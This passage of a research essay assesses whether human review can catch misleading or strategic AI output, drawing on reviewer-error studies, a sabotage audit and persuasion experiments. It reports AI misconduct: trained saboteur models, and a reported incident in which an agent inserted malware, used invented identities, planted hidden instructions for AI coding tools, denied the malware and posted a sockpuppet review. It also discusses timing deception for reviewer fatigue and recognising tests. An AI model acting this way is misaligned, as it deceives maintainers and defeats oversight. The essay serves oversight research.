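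The carry-over could happen even if people and small models have different blind spots. The first verifier accepted solutions full of obvious mistakes, which people could easily reject. As later verifiers learned to reject these, the wrong solutions that still got through had to look more like correct ones. People are more likely to miss one wrong division in a page of otherwise correct work than a page of nonsense. On this account, the sneaky prover learned very little about people, and a system trained on human verdicts might find weaknesses specific to people.

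The verifier's size also mattered. Training with a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to solutions padded with phrases about "useful concepts". One of them gave people's ages in dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The helpful solutions produced with this verifier were also hard to read. The researchers had not tuned the training carefully for each size, so better settings might have helped.

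A more robust verifier doesn't guarantee more legible solutions. In the variant that rewarded only convincing the verifier, which resembles RLHF, the verifier became more robust in some respects, but human accuracy did not improve significantly in the pilot.

### Forty-five seconds of school maths

Most adults could solve these problems with ten minutes and a calculator, so the time limit held the reviewers back. The instructions told them that they might not have time to read everything.

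The short time limit probably caused some of the contractors' extra errors on solutions from the prover trained only for right answers, because those solutions were long. With more time, a reviewer might have got through the repetition and reached the right verdict, though she would have had more trouble with the unintelligible solutions. A calculator would expose the error in the painting problem within seconds, but not the wrong multiplier in the problem about Shawna's age, where the arithmetic is correct.

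The scoring may also have counted some careful judgements as mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues define a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, but they asked contractors to judge the whole solution. If they scored contractors by that definition, anyone who rejected a solution because of a faulty step would have been marked wrong when the final answer was correct.

School maths is also an unusually easy subject for training a verifier, because every problem has one known answer and the steps follow a fairly standard pattern. The researchers used a single set of problems and didn't test whether the training carries over to other subjects. They expect the training to be less useful where correct answers are hard or expensive to obtain, which is also where reviewers have the most trouble checking the AI's work.

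The helpful prover result is good evidence that training against a small model can make simple solutions easier for hurried people to judge. It is much weaker evidence about reviewers who lack expertise rather than time. A hurried contractor misses a wrong division because she never gets to it, and another minute might be enough for her to catch it, but someone reviewing a proof in an unfamiliar field can read every line and still not see the error.

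## What reviewers expect, and how rare the deception is

The contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' study judged about as many wrong solutions as right ones, and they knew their job was to tell them apart. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were wrong. Judges in consultancy experiments know from the start that their adviser may be lying. Even the clinicians who were not warned received wrong advice in 30% to 50% of their cases. By contrast, an AI system in real use might mislead someone once in a thousand outputs, and that person might never have seen it happen before.

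Reviewers' expectations affect what they notice even when the number of errors stays the same. Braz and colleagues found that one sentence about security led many more reviewers to notice a logged password. Rarity has a separate effect, which psychologists have studied mostly by asking people to find things in pictures.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of disease.

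The effect also occurs among experts doing their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

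The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, though the researchers had rated most of those seven as difficult. Most of the other differences between the laboratory and the clinic should have made readers less careful, since no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

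Part of the explanation is that people need more evidence before they report something rare, which usually also reduces false alarms. Evans and colleagues' radiologists wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though the difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues consider such caution sensible in most of life; a light in the sky, for example, is probably not a flying saucer. It is less sensible in cancer screening, because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

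Attention may matter as well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Lowering the standard of evidence won't help much when someone's mind has drifted, because she isn't weighing the evidence.

A reviewer also has to look for many kinds of problem, each rarer than problems in general. In a phone game about airport security, players looked for 78 forbidden items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Someone reviewing AI output who often sees invented quotations might therefore get good at finding them but still miss a kind of deception she has met only once.

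These were all searches for objects in images. Checking an argument or a program involves more reasoning, and the size of the effect may be different there.

### What a suspicion is worth

Even a reviewer whose attention never slipped would have trouble if misleading outputs were rare. Suppose she catches 90% of misleading outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The table shows what happens when she reviews 100,000 outputs.

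| Share of outputs that are misleading | Misleading outputs she flags | Good outputs she flags | Share of her flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| One in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| One in 50 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| One in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Her skill is the same in every row. She can trust her suspicions in an experiment where half the outputs are misleading, but in an office where one in 1,000 is, about 55 of every 56 outputs she flags are fine.

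If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, she will spend more than nine hours on average for each deception she finds. That is worthwhile if missing a deception would hurt the company more than losing nine hours of her time, which it easily could. But she loses time every day and sees the benefit perhaps once a year. Her colleagues, who have to redo the work or wait for it, will also learn that her warnings are nearly always wrong.

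The obvious response is for the reviewer to flag only what looks really bad. Suppose she now catches 60% of misleading outputs and flags 0.5% of good ones. Her false flags fall from 4,995 to about 500, and 11% of her flags are correct. Her overall accuracy rises from 95.0% to 99.5%, but she misses 40 of every 100 deceptions instead of 10.

For half of her flags to be correct while she still catches 90% of the deceptions, she could flag no more than about one good output in 1,100. Few people could be that precise, but a second check can help. If another reviewer with the original rates checked everything she flagged, and their mistakes were independent, about a quarter of the outputs they both flagged would be misleading. Both would flag 81% of the deceptions. In practice, their mistakes may well overlap, because two people can be suspicious of the same odd but harmless output.

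A reviewer can act on a suspicion without rejecting the output. At 1.8%, it would be quite reasonable to run one more test, but not to accuse a system of deception or throw away its work. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has no good way to act on a suspicion that is probably wrong but might be important.

### Approving an agent's commands

AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks by running commands on a computer, have made this an everyday problem. Many ask the user's permission before running a command, and the user may approve dozens in a session, nearly all of them harmless.

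Scalex.dev runs a browser game in which players have limited time to approve or deny commands from AI agents. Its report, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, updated in August 2026, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player approved about a third of the dangerous commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every command they saw.

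This is observational data from a game, and the operator says it isn't an academic study. The players chose to take part, many probably after reading about the game on a forum for programmers, and they could lose only points. Some commands were ambiguous because their danger depended on things the player couldn't see. There were so many decisions that chance hardly affects the overall figure, but the players may still be atypical and the commands unrealistic.

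The game was easier than real work because it warned players about threats and because about 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company removed both advantages. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run.

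Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could learning, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more common in the later group.

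The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and the players missed about a third. This is consistent with rarity and surprise making people miss more, but the two groups also differed in the commands they reviewed, their motives and what they thought they were doing. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to protect than a real user.

Anthropic published the study to support making its automatic check the default in place of manual approval. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands it blocked in that test, so readers can't work out what share of blocked commands would be real threats when threats are rare.

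Anthropic also takes users' 97% approval rate for permission requests as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the rate is weak evidence of it. When one output in 1,000 is misleading, the careful reviewer in the table approves about 95% of what she sees because most of it is fine. Anthropic's planted command is much better evidence because the researchers knew the right decision.

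### Test items in the queue

Airports make threats seem less rare by using threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require threat image projection. It gives officers feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and airports use the results to identify officers who need more training.

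A company could do the same with AI output by slipping known misleading examples into a reviewer's work. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs a week, one of them misleading, and the company adds 50 test items. At the original rates of 90% and 5%, nearly half of her flags are right, so being suspicious no longer feels like a waste of time. But nearly all of the correct flags are on test items. Once the software reveals which items were tests, her remaining flags are as likely to be right as before, which is less than 2%. The test items may keep her looking, but somebody still has to investigate about 50 false alarms a week.

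Laboratory results on whether test items help are mixed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding test items with feedback helped them find more of the other Ts without increasing false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

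Chen and Howe (2016) had less success in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared having two people search each image with having one person search half as many images, plus enough test items to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the test items, as a hospital would have to. In their more realistic experiment, which used blurred discs as tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. The researchers concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

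False alarms were very rare in Becker and colleagues' experiments, where a T was easy to recognize once someone looked at it. Much AI output is harder to judge, like the blurred discs, so a company that adds test items should probably expect more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

The test items also have to resemble the real targets. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for both Ts and Os, but all the test items contained the same letter, and the students got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes similar to the letter that appeared most often in the test items. Chen and Howe describe an earlier search experiment in which a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help people find a rare gun.

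This is a serious problem for catching AI deception. An airport knows what a gun looks like, but a company can insert only the kinds of misleading output it has already seen or thought of. Its reviewers may then look harder for those kinds and no harder for anything else.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test items. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport security officers rate 600 images from the system at their own airport. The officers judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% for threats added to bags. Officers at that airport found 88% of the fictional threats, but they might not find 88% of real ones if they recognised some of the fakes as fakes.

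### Auditing a whole model

A reviewer who studies a model instead of a single output can look through thousands of outputs for the few that matter. Anthropic does this before it releases a model, partly because it uses Claude to help develop later versions, and a misaligned model could sabotage that work.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 test of such an audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two benign versions for comparison. An AI auditing agent put each model through about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

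Bowman judged all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at over 97% for each of the three saboteurs and under 50% for the two benign models. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, but his result is stronger evidence than those odds alone because he also found clear examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. It had usually detected the other two models' sabotage in individual conversations, but lost these findings when it combined thousands of conversations into average scores and a summary. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The benign models in this test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs' averages stand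 out less. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the auditor would have succeeded by itself if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers did not train any of these models to hide from an audit. Two of the models had learned from examples written by a model with instructions to be subtle, but they still sometimes sabotaged work openly, and even stated their aim in their reasoning. The audit therefore tested whether Anthropic would notice sabotage that a model made little effort to conceal. Bowman also knew he was looking for saboteurs, and three of the five models were saboteurs. In a real audit, sabotage would presumably be much rarer, and suspicions of benign models, which Bowman also had here, would make up a larger share of the total.

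An audit of thousands of conversations can catch rare behaviour, but it may miss very rare behaviour. If a model openly sabotaged one conversation in 100, an audit of 2,100 would almost certainly include some examples. At one in 1,000, the audit would have a 12% chance of containing none, and at one in 10,000, an 81% chance. These figures assume the model behaves the same way in an audit as in real use. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model might recognise the test and behave well, or sabotage work only when it was certain the situation was real. Running more conversations of the same kind wouldn't expose a model that did either.

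## What the results imply for oversight of strategic AI systems

Experiments like these often serve as evidence that human review can't be the only safeguard against a strategic system, one that anticipates what its reviewer will notice. The argument has four premises:

1. Competent reviewers miss many ordinary errors.
2. They miss more when someone selects the output to look right.
3. A strategic system would select at least as hard.
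4. Real reviewers are no better placed than the people in the experiments.

Therefore, human review alone will not reliably catch a strategic system.

Review can still be useful if this conclusion is right. Most companies would want a reviewer who catches nine deceptions in ten, even though she isn't reliable if the tenth does serious harm.

### Premise 1: reviewers miss ordinary errors

Few of the experiments used ordinary errors, which is a good reason to doubt this premise. OpenAI's contractors looked for bugs that an AI critic would miss, and the researchers in Pakistan themselves put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations. Palod and colleagues used a model's own mistakes but showed them to high-school graduates, who were hardly competent to review engineering entrance exams. Researchers also have little use for errors that everybody catches, so published experiments probably contain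 too many difficult ones.

Better support comes from outside AI. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers in their normal workload, though nobody had designed those cancers to escape notice. For AI output, OpenAI found that second contractors gave poor ratings to 6% of the answers that a first contractor had called flawless. Neither percentage measures how often a lawyer or an accountant would miss an error. But the premise requires only that the rate be well above zero, which seems safe to assume.

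### Premise 2: they miss more when the output looks right

A proper test of this premise would give the same reviewers two sets of equally wrong outputs, one of them selected to look right. Hardly anyone has done this. The consultancy experiments, for instance, had no advisers who were honestly mistaken. A student who defended the wrong answer after misreading the story might have persuaded as many judges as one who knew it was wrong.

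The existing evidence varies with what made the output misleading. In McAleese and colleagues' study, planted bugs were harder to find than natural ones, but the natural bugs were all ones that somebody had already found. Assistants with a hidden aim moved many more people to harmful choices than a neutral assistant did, though choosing a fitness tracker is a different task from deciding whether to approve an answer. Kirchner and colleagues' evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge comes from ten contractors.

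Wen and colleagues came closest to the right comparison. On questions their model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose by roughly 18 to 24 percentage points. The dispute over how they trained the model doesn't affect that result.

Simple arithmetic also supports the premise. Suppose a system can write ten wrong answers to a question, and reviewers would accept five of them 20% of the time and the other five 60% of the time. If the system picks at random, reviewers accept its choice 40% of the time. If it picks one of the more convincing answers three times out of four, they accept its choice 50% of the time. Selection will raise the acceptance rate whenever some wrong answers are more convincing than others and the system can identify them better than chance. Only experiments can show how large the effect is, and the best estimates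 so far come from Wen and colleagues' small models.

### Premise 3: a strategic system would select at least as hard

GPT-4 lied far less convincingly in consultancy than people did. Michael and colleagues thought that the model might not yet be able to deceive as well as a human, or that their prompts might not have brought out its full ability. If AI systems are bad liars, reviewers might catch deliberate deception more easily than honest mistakes.

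Newer models argue much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting with a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

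The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did (3.1 to 6.1). Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did. AI was also better at raising money. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, they gave about 15 pence more on average after talking to AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser.

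The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Liu and colleagues had linked Claude's success with quiz questions to words that express certainty, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, AI persuaders used fewer such words than people did, and persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12.

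Changing someone's view of a policy is different from getting a wrong output past a reviewer. Views on policy have no ground truth, so these experiments can't provide a false acceptance rate. The listeners only had to give an opinion, whereas a reviewer is supposed to look for faults. Thirty-seven claims may overwhelm a listener, but they also give a reviewer more to check, and one provable falsehood could discredit the rest. Some outputs can also get past review without persuading anyone. For example, a malicious line of code may be hardest to catch if it looks as ordinary as the lines around it.

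In a result relevant to review, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). But checking claims wasn't the listeners' task, and a reviewer with the time and a reason to look things up might do better. The researchers mention that misaligned AI systems could try to persuade the people who audit them, but they didn't test this.

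Consultancy is closer to review, and the trend there is worrying. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Even so, "at least as hard" may be an overstatement. Wen and colleagues' coding model learned from many rewarded attempts, and any wrong program would do as long as it passed two easy tests. A strategic system might have few reviews to learn from. It would also need the reviewer to accept a particular kind of wrong output, such as a program that leaks passwords, so it would have fewer versions to choose from. However, it could wait for a task in which the harmful version looks natural. Current models probably argue well enough to mislead many reviewers, but nobody has measured how well they can select output for a purpose of their own.

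### Premise 4: real reviewers are no better placed

People in the experiments worked under limits that professionals can often avoid. Some had three minutes or less for each decision, and most couldn't ask a colleague for a second opinion or send the work back with a question. They would surely have done better with a day and a team.

Some judges in these experiments had advantages over real reviewers. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the right answer immediately after every session to help them improve. They warn that such feedback may not be available once a system is in use. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching answers, although continuing would have lowered her score only slightly.

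The best evidence on real reviewers' workloads comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

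| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same months as the growth in volume, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

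He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, and reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones. Perhaps people were good at choosing which changes to approve without comment. However, a company undoes a change only after someone notices a problem, so the share of undone changes is weak evidence about flaws that are meant to stay hidden.

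Review is also limited elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, get no review at all, and that the reviews they do get usually come from AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people now write fewer review comments per line of code in open-source AI projects. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is one person's account, but it comes from the kind of company where oversight of a strategic system would matter most.

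A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. But its data are correlational, so the reason could be that teams with too much to review are the ones that turn to AI. We also don't know how much fatigue and automation bias affect people who review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists both among the questions that still need controlled experiments.

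The premise therefore seems right for high-volume routine work, where reviewers may work under worse conditions than the people in the experiments. It is wrong for the occasional decision that a company gives to several experts with enough time. But a strategic system would have good reason to hide its deception in the routine work.

### One review and many

The premises describe a single review, but a harmful plan might have to pass several. Suppose a plan needs ten deceptive outputs and reviewers accept each one 65% of the time, about the rate for Wen and colleagues' trained reading model. If the decisions are independent, all ten would pass only about 1% of the time, so even mediocre reviewers would provide good protection.

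That calculation assumes that one rejection ends the plan. A reviewer who finds an invented quotation will probably take it for an honest mistake, ask for a correction and carry on. A system that needs only one success could then keep trying. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time even against a much better reviewer, who accepts only 20% of deceptive outputs.

How well review works depends heavily on what happens after a reviewer rejects misleading output. If the company only corrects the output, the system loses almost nothing when an attempt to mislead fails, whereas investigating why the output was wrong makes each attempt risky for the system. The experiments ended with the reviewer's decision, so they can't show which response is more common.

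### Timing, learning and behaviour under test

In these experiments, the researchers either decided which outputs would be wrong or used whatever mistakes the model made, so no system could time its deception for when the reviewer was tired. Timing could matter a lot, because the professional testers in Anthropic's study blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. If fatigue or habit caused this drop, a system that waited would cut its risk of being blocked by about 70%. An average false acceptance rate doesn't capture this risk, because a strategic system would choose conditions that were worse than average for the reviewer.

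A strategic system could also learn from earlier reviews. GPT-4 could see a judge's stated probabilities during a consultancy, but it started each session with no record of the previous ones. A coding agent could read years of an engineer's comments and work out which problems she never mentions.

Learning might help less than this suggests. The coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had transcripts of their conversations, marked with how much each had changed the listener's view. Their persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. But they had only eight hours, and a model could learn from the reviews of all its copies.

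A more basic problem is that a strategic system may recognise a test and behave well during it. An experimenter can measure how often reviewers accept a system's deceptive outputs only if the system produces some during the experiment. If it doesn't, she will find nothing wrong with the system and won't learn whether reviewers would catch its deception. She can instruct or train another model to deceive, as most of these researchers did, but that measures how well reviewers handle the kind of deception she had in mind, which may differ from the system's own.

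*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes the reviewer's mistakes in its analysis of soundness. Its mathematical guarantees depend on limits to how often a check passes a false claim and how often the reviewer carries out the check incorrectly. A strategic system could choose moments when these errors are most likely, so the limits would have to hold even then. Nobody has established such limits for human reviewers.

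### The open-source maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent adapted its deception to its reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had been running agents on a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

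In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of its task. It researched the project's maintainers. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduces the sequence of events from AISI's technical report:

1. The agent opened a pull request that supposedly fixed a crash.
2. It emailed both maintainers under invented identities. It also posted a fake bug report with hidden instructions for AI coding tools to run its code.
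3. Someone warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, and the agent denied it.
4. The agent used a second account to post a favourable review, a few minutes later so that it would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for checking the code.

A maintainer refused the code.

The agent lied to reviewers and changed its tactics when someone became suspicious, although AISI never told it to deceive anyone. Even as a single case, this makes strategic deception harder to dismiss as hypothetical, and it supports the idea that a system might tailor what it presents to its reviewers.

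We can't tell from this case how often reviewers catch such attempts. One success in one attempt is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The maintainer also had help from someone who had posted a warning and a member of the public who had tested the code in an isolated environment, and we don't know what the maintainer would have decided without them. AISI discovered the activity from unusual network traffic three days after it began, and says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

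Failed deceptions are also more likely to be discovered than successful ones. AISI can partly correct for this because it keeps records of what its agents did. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. A scan like this can find an attempt even if its target never noticed, but it covers only AISI's own tests.

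The test conditions probably made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given the open internet access and the missing filters. AISI is also unsure to what extent the agent thought the scenario was fictional. This case is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often AI systems deceive people in ordinary use, but the maintainer would have approved real malware whatever the agent believed.

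### How professional sign-off differs

Organisations already rely on people to approve work they haven't redone. An accounting partner signs off an audit that junior staff carried out, and a senior engineer approves a bridge design after checking some of the calculations. Like someone overseeing an AI system, they see only part of the work and judge it partly by what they know of its author. If this kind of partial review is good enough for bridge designs, it might seem good enough for AI.

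Errors from a strategic AI system may be concentrated where the reviewer has stopped looking, which isn't usually true of mistakes in a bridge design. Professionals who face deliberate deception don't just read more carefully; they also seek independent evidence. An auditor who suspects fraud asks the bank to confirm the company's balance, because the company may have forged its own papers. Reviewers of AI output can similarly check evidence that the system didn't produce or choose, such as the original source of a quotation.

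Oversight also relies on feedback after mistakes. An engineer learns from a crack in a bridge, and a doctor may learn from a patient who comes back. This feedback is often slow and incomplete, but no one has arranged for it to miss the errors that matter. A strategic system would choose deceptions whose effects stayed hidden or looked like someone else's fault. Its reviewer could go for years without hearing of a mistake and become more confident in both the system and her own judgment.

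Liability gives professionals a reason to be careful. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her licence, and a junior engineer who hid a problem from her can lose his job. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Someone who approves an AI system's work can also be held accountable, but the system has no licence or salary to lose. A company can retrain it or shut it down, which might deter a strategic system or give it a stronger reason to hide problems.

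Licensing also assumes that the expert understands what she is approving. Bodkin and colleagues point out that existing rules, such as those for nuclear operators, cover systems with well-understood principles, whereas nobody fully understands how a large AI model produces its behaviour. They propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for AI research to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the research until someone understands it.

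Such audits would discourage people from approving work they haven't read. They would be less useful against careful deception, because an engineer could explain a program's design well without knowing about a flaw the system had hidden in it. To test whether engineers catch such flaws, a company would have to plant some itself.

Professional sign-off also works better because people make different mistakes. Suppose 100 junior engineers each work on one project, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a certain error that reviewers overlook. On average, one project will have the error, and it is extremely unlikely that all 100 will. If copies of one AI system do all the work and share a weakness, the average could still be one project, but with a 1% chance that all 100 have the error and a 99% chance that none do. A strategic system could make this worse by coordinating its copies.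 In AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Correlated errors can also help the reviewer. Once someone discovers a deception in one project, the company knows what to look for in the other 99 and has reason to distrust every copy.

This benefit depends on someone making the first discovery, and AI models now do more of the reviewing. They may share the weaknesses of the systems they review. Carro and colleagues also tested weaker AI models as judges, and debate made some of them more accurate and others less accurate. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that AI models may favour output that resembles their own. It proposes planting known bugs in realistic pull requests, then comparing reviewers that use the same model that wrote the code, a related model or an independent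 one. Until someone runs this comparison, a company can't assume that a second AI model will find problems the first has hidden.
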